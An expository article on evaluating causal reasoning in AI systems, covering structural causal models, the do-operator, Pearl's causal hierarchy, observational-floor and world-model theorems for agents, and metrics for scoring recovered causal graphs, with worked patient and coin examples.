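# Measuring causal reasoning in AI systems and telling it apart from correlation

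## Causal models, interventions and what accuracy measures

Causal reasoning means working out what causes what, such as whether a drug cures a disease, whether a higher price drives customers away, or whether a patient who died would have lived on another treatment. Prediction is a different and often easier task because it can use any stable regularity. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of yellow fingertips, which may help a dentist predict gum disease. Quitting smoking might improve the gums, but bleaching the fingers would not.

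People now often ask AI systems causal questions, and researchers have proposed many ways to score the answers. The scores are hard to interpret because a system can answer correctly by working out what a change would do or by having learned which answers usually go with which questions, and the answers look the same either way. Telling the two apart requires an exact account of what a causal claim is. Many of the tests use the account given by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and his collaborators, which Pearl (2018) briefly summarizes in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*.

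### Models, graphs and interventions

The basic object is a structural causal model (SCM). It has one equation for each variable, which determines the variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything the model leaves out. The model also includes a probability distribution over the noise terms. A causal graph leaves out the form of the equations and shows only which variables appear in which, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no cycles. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) points out that the graph's assumptions lie in its missing arrows, because a missing arrow rules out a direct effect while an arrow only allows for one.

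Two small patterns in these graphs cause most of the difficulty in telling causation from correlation. One is the confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Bashir and colleagues imagine a study in which people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease, year after year, in large and representative samples. Richer and better educated people own more bookshelves and also see the dentist more, which produces a real correlation even though bookshelves have no effect on gum disease.

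A collider is a common effect of two variables, and selecting on it can create a false correlation between them. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* (Glymour, 2026) describes a case from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Severely ill people got tests because they were in hospital, and healthcare workers got tests because of their jobs. Among those tested, healthcare workers therefore had severe COVID less often than everyone else, which made the job look protective. This is why "control for everything available" is bad advice. It removes false associations due to the confounders it adjusts for, but it can create new ones if any of the variables are colliders.

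An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, overriding its usual causes. Pearl writes this as do(X = x). In an SCM, the intervention replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. The observational distribution P(Y | X = x) describes how Y is distributed in the cases where X happened to equal x, while the interventional distribution P(Y | do(X = x)) describes how Y would be distributed if someone made X equal x in every case.

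### A worked example

Half of the patients with an invented disease have severe cases (Z = 1) and half have mild cases (Z = 0). Doctors treat (X = 1) 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Among severe cases, 50% recover (Y = 1) with treatment and 40% without it. Among mild cases, 90% recover with treatment and 80% without it. Severity is a confounder because it affects both who gets the treatment and who recovers.

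Three equations produce exactly these numbers. Let U_Z, U_X and U_Y be independent noise terms, each spread evenly between 0 and 1.

- Z = 1 if U_Z < 0.5, otherwise 0
- X = 1 if U_X < 0.2 + 0.6Z, otherwise 0
- Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.8 + 0.1X − 0.4Z, otherwise 0

For a thousand patients, the expected counts are these:

| Group | Patients | Recovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 400 | 200 | 50% |
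| Severe, untreated | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| All treated | 500 | 290 | 58% |
| All untreated | 500 | 360 | 72% |

Treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in both severe and mild cases. The totals in the last two rows misleadingly show treated patients doing 14 points worse, because the treated group is mostly severe cases and the untreated group is mostly mild ones.

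To find what the treatment does, apply the do-operator. Setting X = 1 for everyone deletes the second equation, so severity no longer has any bearing on who gets treatment, and the treated population is now half severe and half mild like the population as a whole. Pearl gives the general formula for a graph of this shape:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z)

In the example:

- P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.70
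- P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60

The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean outcome if everyone were treated minus the mean outcome if nobody were. Here it is therefore a gain of 10 points. Statisticians call this calculation adjusting for Z. It differs from the observational calculation only in its weights. The observed rate among the treated uses the mix of severity among the treated, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.58, and the observed rate among the untreated uses the mix among the untreated, 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72. Adjustment uses the mix in the whole population for both rates.

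Such a reversal occurred in a 1986 comparison of kidney-stone treatments by Charig and colleagues, which Glymour discusses. Open surgery cleared 93.1% of small stones, against 86.7% for a newer, less invasive procedure, and 73.0% of large stones, against 68.8%. With all stones pooled, the newer procedure came out ahead, 82.6% to 78.0%, because doctors had tended to use it on the smaller, easier stones. *Causal Confirmation Measures* applies the adjustment to the same data, weighting each stone size by its share of all patients, and gets rates of about 83% for open surgery and 78% for the newer procedure.

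Adjustment works here because the records include severity and the graph has no other confounder. Identification means showing that a causal quantity can be computed from the available data under stated assumptions, and it comes before estimation. The back-door criterion is a graphical rule for choosing which variables to adjust for. X must not affect any of them, and together they must block every path that starts with an arrow into X. Severity meets both conditions, but a step between treatment and recovery would not, because treatment affects it. Adjusting for such a step would hide part of the effect.

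Park and Lee work through an example in which the confounder, age, is not recorded. Physicians at a clinic give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to the rest. When the model's free parameter is set to 0.1, the observed recovery rates are 0% for treatment 0 and 37.5% for treatment 1. If the clinic gave everyone the same treatment, the rate would be 40% for treatment 0 and 30% for treatment 1. The ranking reverses, as in the severity example, but here the analyst has no age data to adjust for.

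A randomized trial avoids this problem. If a coin flip determines who gets the treatment, no patient characteristic, recorded or not, can influence the choice, and the two groups are alike on average. In the severity example, a large trial would give 70% and 60% directly.

### Three rungs of causal question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, or rungs, by the information needed to answer them. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) named this scheme the Pearl Causal Hierarchy and described its levels as seeing, doing and imagining.

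| Rung | Plain question | In the patient example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | What does seeing X tell us about Y? | How likely is recovery for a patient who got the treatment? | 58% |
| Intervention | What happens to Y if someone sets X? | How likely would recovery be if everyone got the treatment? | 70% |
| Counterfactual | What would Y have been in this case, had X been different? | A severe patient went untreated and did not recover. Would treatment have worked? | 1 chance in 6 |

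For the last answer, a severe, untreated patient recovers when U_Y is below 0.4, so this patient, who did not recover, must have had a U_Y of 0.4 or higher. With treatment, the threshold would have been 0.5, so the patient would have recovered only if U_Y was between 0.4 and 0.5. That interval covers 0.1 of the 0.6 range still possible, which gives a probability of one in six.

That figure depends on the equations, not just the recovery rates. Suppose the noise that decides recovery with treatment were independent of the noise that decides recovery without it. Every rate in the patient table would stay the same, as would the 70% and the 60%, but the answer to the counterfactual question would be one chance in two. No trial could determine which answer is right, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. More generally, Pearl points out that answers on a higher rung yield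 answers on the lower ones, but not the reverse. In particular, there is a formal proof that observations alone, however many, cannot determine what an intervention would do.

### The best predictor can give the wrong advice

Suppose a hospital trains a model on the patient records that uses only treatment status to predict whether a patient recovers. The hospital scores it by mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for recovery, 0 otherwise). In a group where a share r recovers, predicting p gives an expected error of r(1 − r) + (p − r)², which is smallest when p = r. The best predictions from treatment status alone are therefore the recovery rates P(Y | X), 58% for the treated and 72% for the untreated, which give an error of 0.2226.

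Predicting the correct interventional probabilities of recovery, 70% for treated patients and 60% for untreated ones, gives an error of 0.2370. Predicting the overall recovery rate of 65% for everyone gives a lower error of 0.2275. On this score, a model that has the effect of treatment exactly right ranks below one that ignores treatment.

Suppose the hospital takes the best predictor as advice and stops treating patients. Recovery falls from 65% to 60%, whereas treating everyone would have raised it to 70%. Collecting more records of the same kind would only make the estimates of 58% and 72% more precise.

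The predictor correctly predicts what happens to patients when doctors treat them as they do now. In *From algorithms to action*, van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024) point out that outcome prediction models in cancer care assume that treatment decisions will go on as before, even though clinicians consult the models to change those decisions. Their example is a model that correctly predicts shorter survival for lung-cancer patients with fast-growing tumors. A clinician might then withhold palliative radiotherapy from these patients, thinking they will not live long enough to benefit. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the decision harms the patients who would have benefited most. They die sooner, and a follow-up study would still find the model accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that this can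 happen even in a simple setting with one yes-or-no patient characteristic, and its numerical experiments produce such cases without extreme treatment effects.

Giving the model more variables sometimes helps. A predictor that sees severity as well as treatment has an error of 0.197, and comparing its predictions with and without treatment, at either level of severity, gives the correct effect of 10 points. The more accurate predictor gives the right effect here only because severity is the sole confounder, and we can't tell from an error score whether that is true.

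The more accurate of two models is not always better for estimating effects, even when both include the right variables. Doutreligne and Varoquaux (2025), in *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference*, simulate a case in which a random forest, a flexible machine-learning method, predicts outcomes better than a linear model but estimates the treatment's effect worse. Few of the sickest patients in the simulation had gone untreated, so the forest had little data on how such patients would fare without treatment. Its errors there barely changed its overall score, but they distorted its estimate of the effect, which is the difference between outcomes with and without treatment. Across a large set of simulations and three health-care datasets, mean squared error was the worst of the criteria they compared for choosing a model to estimate effects.

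Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object to the claim that non-causal prediction models are futile or even harmful. They argue that such models aim to give a person's probability of an outcome, so it doesn't matter whether the inputs cause that outcome. This seems right, since a hospital planning next month's beds under its current practices wants the 58% and the 72%. The harm comes from reading a prediction as a causal effect, which even specialists do fairly often. *Prediction or causality*, a review of 180 observational studies from leading medical journals, found the two mixed up in 46.

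An AI system should answer 58% when asked about patients who happened to get the treatment, and 70% when asked what would happen if everyone got it. An intervention-sensitive model is one whose predictions change correctly when a variable is set from outside instead of merely observed. Measuring accuracy on the hospital's records cannot show whether a system has this property, because none of the recorded treatments were set from outside.

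### Causal knowledge and causal reasoning

Even when a test question is directly about an intervention, the answer may not show whether the system used causal knowledge or causal reasoning. Causal knowledge is a stored fact, such as that smoking causes cancer. Causal reasoning means deriving an effect from structure or data given in the question, such as calculating a gain of 10 points from four recovery rates and the share of severe patients.

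If the patient story is about an antibiotic for bacterial pneumonia, a system can correctly answer that the treatment helps by remembering that antibiotics work against bacteria, without using the data. It gets the same score as a system that adjusted for severity. A system that used the data but only compared 58% with 72% would answer no and get no credit. Giving the drug an invented name prevents the first system from relying on recall.

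Early tests of language models mostly used everyday causes and effects. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) criticize these tests for mixing knowledge with reasoning. The two are hard to separate in everyday material. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), for example, uses scenarios such as a glass of water spilled on a table, where no one could infer the outcome without knowing something about water and tables. Its experiments also found that people's answers to everyday causal questions shift with details that ought not to matter, so human scores on such questions don't measure pure reasoning either.

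Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, tested directly for recall by giving a language model only the name of a well-known textbook causal graph, Asia, and asking it to list the variables. It scored 0.75 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong and missing items. The medical variables can't be inferred from the word "Asia", so the model must have recalled them from memory. For a graph of Alzheimer's disease published after the model's training data ended, the score on the same test was 0.

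They also compared how well a language-model method recovered the arrows when it had the variables. Its F1 score was 0.93 on Asia and 0.54 on the Alzheimer's graph. Some of that drop is probably because the Alzheimer's graph is harder to recover, since the five experts behind it disagreed a good deal. Srivastava and colleagues note that a system that only remembers established relationships could still save a scientist time when drawing a new graph, because most studies mix familiar variables with new ones. Such a system would help less with the new variables.

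One way to reduce the mixing is to drop questions that models can answer from memory. *METER* (2026), a test of causal reasoning about a supplied passage, filters out questions that models can solve without seeing the passage. On the remaining questions, models were often unfaithful to the passage when the questions came from the higher rungs. The filter can still miss questions where wording in the passage gives the answer away.

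## Why performance on observed data cannot show that a system understands interventions

Suppose two coins, X and Y, always show the same face, 1 half of the time and 0 the other half. Someone might toss X and turn Y to match, or toss Y and turn X to match, or a hidden third coin might determine both. The records look the same in all three cases, but setting X to 1 affects Y only in the first.

| How the pair arises | Chance of Y = 1 when X happens to be 1 | Chance of Y = 1 when someone sets X to 1 |
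|---|---|---|
| Y copies X | 1 | 1 |
| X copies Y | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both copy a hidden coin | 1 | 0.5 |

The last column follows from deleting the equation for X, as in the patient example. If Y copies X, then Y must become 1. If X copies Y, the deleted equation was the only link between the coins, and Y remains a fair toss.

A system that predicts Y from X scores 100% on these records in all three cases, and it will still score 100% on a million new ones. The probability of any given record is the same in every row of the table, so the score cannot be used to tell the rows apart. An analyst could adjust for severity in the patient records because they included it, but these records contain nothing to adjust for.

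A lack of correlation also doesn't show that a treatment has no effect. Bareinboim and colleagues describe two models in which treatment and recovery are uncorrelated, but the treatment works in only one. Each patient has two hidden variables, U1 and U2, each set to 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip. In the first model, U1 decides treatment and U2 decides recovery, so the treatment does nothing. In the second, patients get the treatment when U1 = U2. They recover if U1 = 1, or if they are treated while U1 = 0 and U2 = 1. Without intervention, nobody meets that last condition, because patients whose U1 and U2 differ go untreated. Both models therefore produce the four combinations of treatment and recovery equally often. But treating everyone leaves the recovery rate at 50% in the first model and raises it to 75% in the second.

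### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such ambiguity is typical. In their theorem, a higher rung "collapses" to a lower one, relative to a model M, if every model that has the same observed variables and agrees with M on the lower rung also agrees with M on the higher one. If intervention collapsed to association, any model that fit the observational distribution would give the correct effects of interventions.

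The causal hierarchy theorem states that the set of structural causal models with any such collapse has Lebesgue measure zero. The theorem covers acyclic models with finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many values, and models that agree on all three rungs count as one.

The rungs "almost always" stay distinct in the sense of Lebesgue measure, which generalizes length, area and volume. The theorem treats each model as a point in a space whose coordinates are probabilities. The exceptions have zero volume in that space, just as a line has zero area in a square, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution would have zero probability of being an exception.

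Bareinboim and colleagues prove that observed data never determine the effects of every intervention by constructing a rival for any given model M. If some variable in M affects another, the rival has a single hidden noise term that sets all the variables, with the same frequencies as in M. This rival matches the observed data exactly, but none of its variables affects another, so it disagrees with M about some intervention. The hidden third coin is an example. If no variable in M affects another, the rival needs an effect that never shows up in the observed data. For example, a treatment might help only patients who would otherwise go untreated.

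The proof for counterfactuals takes two settings of the noise that lead to different outcomes under the same intervention, and swaps those outcomes in a small share of cases. When done correctly, the swap leaves every interventional probability unchanged but changes the probability that a patient would both recover with treatment and die without it.

The word "almost" matters only for the step from interventions to counterfactuals. If Y always copies X exactly, experiments determine what Y would have been in every case, so the counterfactual rung collapses to the interventional one. The step from association to intervention has no such exceptions, because for every model there is another that produces the same observational data but different effects under intervention.

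Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference from observed data is still possible. The theorem concerns what the data determine on their own, and added assumptions can rule out other causal models that fit the same data. If we know that the arrow runs from X to Y and that the coins have no common cause, then the probabilities for Y are the same whether we set X to 1 or observe it at 1. In the patient example, knowing the graph was enough to get the correct 70% from the records. Milder assumptions can recover parts of the graph. A common one, called faithfulness, is that when two variables are independent in the data, the cause is the structure of the graph and not two effects that happen to cancel out. Faithfulness would not help us find the direction of the arrow between the coins, because they are correlated whichever way it points.

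The theorem also does not show that language models lack correct beliefs about interventions, because their training text is not purely observational. It includes the results of trials and plain statements about what causes what. But if a test contains only observed cases, a system with correct beliefs about interventions and one with incorrect beliefs can get the same score.

### The observational floor

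*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) quantifies how wrong a system could be, which the hierarchy theorem does not do. The paper's measure, interventional risk, is the share of permitted interventions on which a candidate model's answer differs from the true system's. An intervention is permitted if it departs from the observed case by no more than a chosen amount.

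Their "observational floor" theorem applies to any method that learns only from observations. Write V for the set of models that fit the data perfectly and R(P, P′) for the share of interventions on which two models disagree. Then, for at least one possible truth in V,

expected interventional risk ≥ ½ × the largest R(P, P′) among models in V.

In the coin example, suppose a system has to give the probability that Y = 1 if someone sets X to 1, and we score it by how far off it is. The right answer is 1 if Y copies X and 0.5 if X copies Y. The system gets the same records in both cases, so it has no basis for answering differently. If it gives an answer p between 0.5 and 1, it is off by 1 − p in the first case and p − 0.5 in the second. These errors add up to 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more. The best it can do is answer 0.75, which is off by 0.25 in either case. The general proof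 is the same argument, with the triangle inequality in place of the arithmetic.

More data of the same kind does not remove this limit. Khanzadeh and colleagues treat each mechanism as a lookup table, with one entry for every combination of values that its direct causes can take. More records can fill the entries that are missing only because the sample is small, but entries for combinations that never occur unless someone intervenes stay empty. For example, if doctors treat every severe case, no number of records will show how severe cases fare untreated.

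In this setup the learner already knows the causal graph, meaning which variables directly affect which. This settles the question about the coins, but removing the floor also requires data that include the relevant combinations.

### Reading shapes or reading colors

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this on images made from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image contains a pointer digit, a left digit and a right digit. Digits of 5 or more count as large. A small pointer selects the left digit, a large pointer selects the right one, and the correct label is 1 if the selected digit is large. The ink ranges from green to red. In the observed images, large digits are close to red and small ones are close to green, so a network can get every label right from either the digits' shapes or their hues.

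Ordinary convolutional networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on held-out images. The researchers then edited one digit at a time, which broke the link between shape and hue. On 26% of the edits, the networks' predictions differed from the correct labels for the shapes.

Agreement on the other 74% of edits does not show a partial grasp of shape. Labels computed from hue alone also match the shape-based labels on 74% of edits, because an edit often falls on a digit that makes no difference to the label. An intervention test, like any other test, therefore needs a baseline.

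When one digit in ten had a random hue during training, the disagreement fell to 3% as the training set grew. More data helped in this case because it occasionally included mismatched combinations of digit and hue.

In the original images, a rule based on hue fits as well as one based on shape. The hue rule counts as a shortcut only because the designers had shape in mind. Such data therefore give a system no basis for picking one of the two as "the" causal rule.

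The researchers also built networks whose internal structure was simple enough to check exactly. Held-out accuracy ranked these networks in the wrong order. Those trained on images where hue always tracked size scored 100.0%, while those trained on images where the two matched only half the time scored 98.7%. But the first group read hue, and a model that reads only shape mispredicted that group's output probability by more than 0.05 on 6% of edits with a cost of up to 0.5. For the second group, the figure was 0%. Changing a digit fully from green to red has a cost of 1, and raising the limit to 1 increased the first group's figure to 32%. An interventional risk therefore means little without the set of interventions used to measure it.

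### Certifying agreement under intervention

If observations leave several models standing, the obvious remedy is to intervene. The difficulty is knowing when to stop, because nobody can try every intervention on a large system. The procedure that Khanzadeh and colleagues propose works as follows:

1. Collect every candidate model that fits the observations.
2. Find the cheapest intervention, within a cost limit, on which two of the remaining candidates disagree.
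3. Run it on the real system and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no intervention within the limit separates the remaining candidates.

If the true model was among the initial candidates, it is never eliminated, because it never predicts a wrong result. The procedure stops when the remaining candidates agree on every intervention within the limit. Since the true model is one of them, their shared predictions are correct, even for interventions that nobody has run. Checking for this agreement does not require knowing which candidate is true.

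Suppose both coins in the earlier example have come up 1, and we set X to 0. If Y turns to 0, Y copies X. If Y stays at 1, a second intervention, setting Y to 0, shows whether X copies Y or both copy a hidden coin. This works only if we can rerun the same case with the same noise, which is impossible with a patient but easy with a neural network, since we can edit an image and feed it in again.

On the digit networks, with a cost limit of 0.5, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image, at a total cost of 4.0. Choosing at random among interventions that separate candidates raised the cost to 5.3, and choosing at random among all permitted interventions raised it to 33.9. The true model was among the candidates for 96% of the images. The researchers checked every certificate against every permitted intervention, and all the certificates for those images held, in 1,728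 runs.

The guarantee is narrow, though, because each certificate covers only one image and the edits within the cost limit. Auditing a hundred images would take well over a thousand interventions. In the worst case, the work required also grows exponentially. These networks pass each digit through a single internal unit, which makes it easy to write down candidate models. An ordinary network spreads its information over many units, so researchers would first have to work out which parts correspond to which variables.

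The procedure can also fail without warning if the true model is not among the candidates. Khanzadeh and colleagues showed this with networks that read the pointer digit through a route that bypassed the internal unit on which every candidate model relied. Certificates about edits to the image were still correct. But when the researchers also allowed interventions that set the internal unit directly (a kind of interchange intervention) and raised the cost limit to 1, 97% of runs ended with a false certificate. The procedure tests only where the candidates disagree, so it did not test their shared false assumption about what the unit does.

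The remedy is to run extra, randomly chosen interventions and compare the results with what the surviving candidates predict. Twenty such checks missed 31% of the false certificates, which is about what simple probability suggests. If the candidates are wrong on 5% of interventions, twenty random checks will miss the problem 36% of the time, and getting that below 5% takes about sixty checks.

### When good decisions imply a causal model

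Good performance under enough interventions implies a correct causal model, but good performance on observed cases does not. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a result of this kind for an agent that sees part of its environment, makes one decision and receives a reward. Interventions then change the environment, and the agent has to decide well in each changed version. Its regret is the gap between its expected reward and the highest expected reward it could have achieved.

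The interventions are "local", meaning that each changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to 1 or flipping it. The theorem also uses mixtures, which choose among local interventions at random with known probabilities. For almost all environments, the optimal decisions under all such mixtures determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable upstream of the payoff. If the agent's regret is at most δ, one can still recover an approximate model. The model's errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and it may lack some weak arrows.

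An agent's decisions can reveal its causal model, as a bet on the coins shows. Suppose an agent wins if it correctly guesses the value of Y. We tell it that we will set X to 1 with probability q, and otherwise set Y to 0. Let p be the chance that Y = 1 after someone sets X to 1. Then Y will be 1 with probability qp, and the agent should switch its bet from 0 to 1 once q exceeds 1/(2p). If Y copies X, p is 1 and the agent should switch at q = 0.5. If X copies Y, p is 0.5 and the agent has no reason to switch before q reaches 1. The value of q at which the agent switches therefore reveals the value of p it is using. Richens and Everitt's proof repeats this with different mixtures of interventions until it has determined every probability in the model.

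This result is consistent with the hierarchy theorem, because decisions under interventions are themselves interventional information. The result is interesting because decisions aimed at a single payoff are enough to show that an agent has the interventional facts right, even about causal relations among variables it never observes. Otherwise, it might seem trivial that an agent which handles all interventions well must have those facts right.

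Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that pursues many goals in one unchanging environment. The environment moves from state to state, with probabilities that depend on the agent's actions. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, and its depth n is the number of subgoals. Suppose that on every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Then its choices determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

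|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method again makes the agent choose between two goals, which are for a given move to work at most k times in a series of attempts or for it to work more than k times. The value of k at which the agent's preference switches shows roughly how often it expects the move to work. For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent within 10% of the best success rate, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.075 at depth 101.

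Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for all goals that concern only the next step while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Even a perfect score on a test made up of one-step decisions therefore cannot show that the agent has learned those probabilities.

The recovered model also contains less causal information than the one in the 2024 theorem. It gives the effects of the agent's own actions, but not the causal relations between variables within the same state. If X and Y are parts of one state, an agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing which affects the other. Handling interventions on the environment requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals within it. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) adds that even perfect knowledge of what each action does does not, in general, determine counterfactuals.

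### How far real evaluations meet the assumptions

Some of the assumptions are easier to meet than they look. In the 2024 theorem, the agent learns directly which intervention has taken place. A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that real agents have to find this out through their senses. That objection is fair for a robot but matters much less for written questions, which usually describe the intervention. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, which is true of someone answering a question but not of someone running a factory. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes that restriction.

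Testing enough interventions is a much bigger problem. A tester can leave each of ten yes-or-no variables alone, set it to 0, set it to 1 or flip it, which makes 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations, not counting mixtures of them. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent which handles fewer interventions well would still reveal part of the causal model, but their theorems do not cover that case. The theorem about goals is less demanding because its proof uses only a small set of simple goals. Nayebi estimates that this set has on the order of the goal depth times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For a toy environment with 20 states and 5 actions, that is on the order of 100,000 goals at depth 50.

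Evaluations also usually report averages, but both theorems assume a limit on regret in every case. That is a strong assumption. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that always act the same way in a given state when pursuing a given goal, and shows that any such agent that isn't optimal will exceed any fixed limit on its failure rate once the goals are deep enough. In the experiments of Richens and colleagues, every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. But the transition probabilities recovered from their choices were accurate on average, and the average error shrank with depth at about the rate in the formula.

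Later theorems support this finding. Nayebi proves that low average regret implies a low average error in the recovered model, even for agents that choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the goal theorem to such agents and to environments that the agent sees only in part. So a good average score on suitable tasks is evidence that the agent has a model that is accurate on average. It does not show that the model is right about any particular cause and effect, because an average error of 2% can mean small errors everywhere or complete failure in a few places.

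Lu and colleagues test which parts of an environment an agent models correctly by certifying one transition at a time, using goals whose success depends on that transition alone. In a simulated maze, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door that lay on certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when it had to fetch a pen and paper that lay on uncertified ones. Certification requires the evaluator to already know the true transition probability or have a good estimate of it. Behavior alone is not enough, because Lu and colleagues prove that for an agent that performs badly on a set of goals, one can always construct a false model of the environment in which the same behavior counts as good.

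Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorems are about what an outsider could work out from the agent's choices. The Alignment Forum post argues that "world model" is therefore a misleading term, since nothing shows that the agent uses such a model internally. This seems right, because a giant table listing the best decision for every intervention would satisfy the 2024 theorem. Whether the agent uses a model or a table hardly matters to someone who only wants to know how it will act under the interventions the theorem covers. But it matters a great deal if the test included only some of those interventions, because a table has no entries for cases it leaves out.

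Finally, the recovery method in the 2024 theorem needs unlimited queries and the agent's exact probability of choosing each action, but a real evaluation has only a limited number of sampled answers. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how many experiments are needed to determine the graph and its probabilities to a given accuracy from such samples.

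## Scoring a recovered causal graph

A system's decisions reveal its causal model only indirectly, so many testers instead have the system produce a causal graph and compare it with the true one. Recovering a graph from data is called causal discovery. Researchers mostly test it on simulated data, because they have to know the true graph. The score has to reflect how bad each mistake is, but the common scores weight the same mistakes differently.

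### Counting wrong arrows

Precision is the share of submitted arrows that are right, and recall is the share of true arrows that the system found. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the true graph has six arrows and a system submits four, three of them right, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.6.

Structural Hamming distance (SHD) counts the pairs of variables whose arrow is missing, extra or reversed in the recovered graph compared with the true graph. A perfect graph scores 0. *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026) points out that conventions vary for reversed arrows. *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (Peters and Bühlmann, 2013) counts a reversal as one error, while *A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal Graphs* (Dhanakshirur, Laumann and colleagues, 2023) counts it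 as two, because one arrow has to be removed and another added.

The definition of F1 varies even more, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a correct arrow. The version in *Assumption violations in causal discovery and the robustness of score matching* (2023) ignores direction, so a graph with every arrow backwards gets a perfect score. *Causal Discovery Under Hard Selection Bias* (2026) gives one score for connections and another for arrowheads. In the arrowhead score, a reversed arrow counts as both a wrong arrowhead and a missing one.

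### Counting wrong effects

The patient example has three arrows, from severity to treatment (Z → X), from severity to recovery (Z → Y) and from treatment to recovery (X → Y). Suppose one system misses only Z → X and another misses only X → Y. Both have a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3, an F1 of 0.8 and an SHD of 1. But the first graph omits the confounding, and anyone who relies on it will think the treatment does harm.

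Peters and Bühlmann designed structural intervention distance (SID) to capture such differences. It counts the ordered pairs of variables for which the estimated graph leads to a wrong interventional distribution. For each pair (i, j), the procedure is:

1. Find the direct causes of i, its "parents", in the estimated graph.
2. If j is one of them, conclude that setting i has no effect on j, since a graph without cycles does not allow a variable to affect its own cause.
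3. Otherwise, calculate the effect of i on j by adjusting for the parents of i.
4. Use the true graph to check whether this answer is right for every distribution that the true graph allows. If not, add one to the SID.

The last step needs no data, because a slight extension of the back-door criterion shows from the graph alone whether an adjustment is valid. A graph with p variables has p(p − 1) ordered pairs, so the patient graph, with three variables, has six. The table shows each effect as the change in percentage points from setting the first variable to 1 instead of 0.

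| Effect | Truth | Graph without Z → X | Graph without X → Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity on treatment | +60 | right | right |
| Severity on recovery | −34 | right | right |
| Treatment on severity | 0 | wrong (+60) | right |
| Treatment on recovery | +10 | wrong (−14) | right |
| Recovery on severity | 0 | right | right |
| Recovery on treatment | 0 | right | wrong (+9) |
| SID | | 2 | 1 |

If the graph omits Z → X, treatment has no parents, so the procedure adjusts for nothing and takes the observed difference between 58% and 72% as the effect. For the same reason, it concludes that treatment makes people severely ill. If the graph omits X → Y instead, severity is still a parent of treatment, and adjusting for it gives the correct gain of 10 points. The only error is the conclusion that recovery affects treatment, which the procedure reaches because the two remain correlated after adjusting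 for severity and the graph lacks the arrow that would account for this.

The graph without X → Y has no path from treatment to recovery, so it implies that the treatment does nothing, and a doctor relying on it would stop treating patients. SID still scores the graph's treatment effect as correct, because parent adjustment calculates an effect even when the graph has no such path.

Reversing an arrow can make more of the estimated effects wrong than leaving it out. If the estimate has X → Z instead of Z → X, severity looks like a result of treatment, and four of the six effects are wrong. The SHD is still 1 if a reversal counts as one error. Peters and Bühlmann prove that a graph over p variables with an SHD of 1 can have an SID of at most 2(p − 1), which is four for three variables, so this example is the worst case.

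They also checked SID against calculated effects. They drew 20,000 pairs of random graphs, generated a linear model for the first graph in each pair, and counted the effects that came out wrong when calculated from the second graph. The count equaled the SID for every pair.

### Other distances

SID does not penalize extra arrows, because unnecessary parents do not bias the adjustment, though they can make it less precise with limited data. Peters and Bühlmann prove that SID is zero exactly when the estimate contains every true arrow. If severity, treatment and recovery were all unrelated, an estimate with all three arrows would have an SID of 0 and an SHD of 3. If instead the patient graph were true and the estimate were empty, the SID would be 4. Peters and Bühlmann suggest also reporting the difference in the number of arrows.

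A system could therefore get a perfect SID by connecting every pair of variables, but only if it knew their causal order, so this is not much of a loophole.

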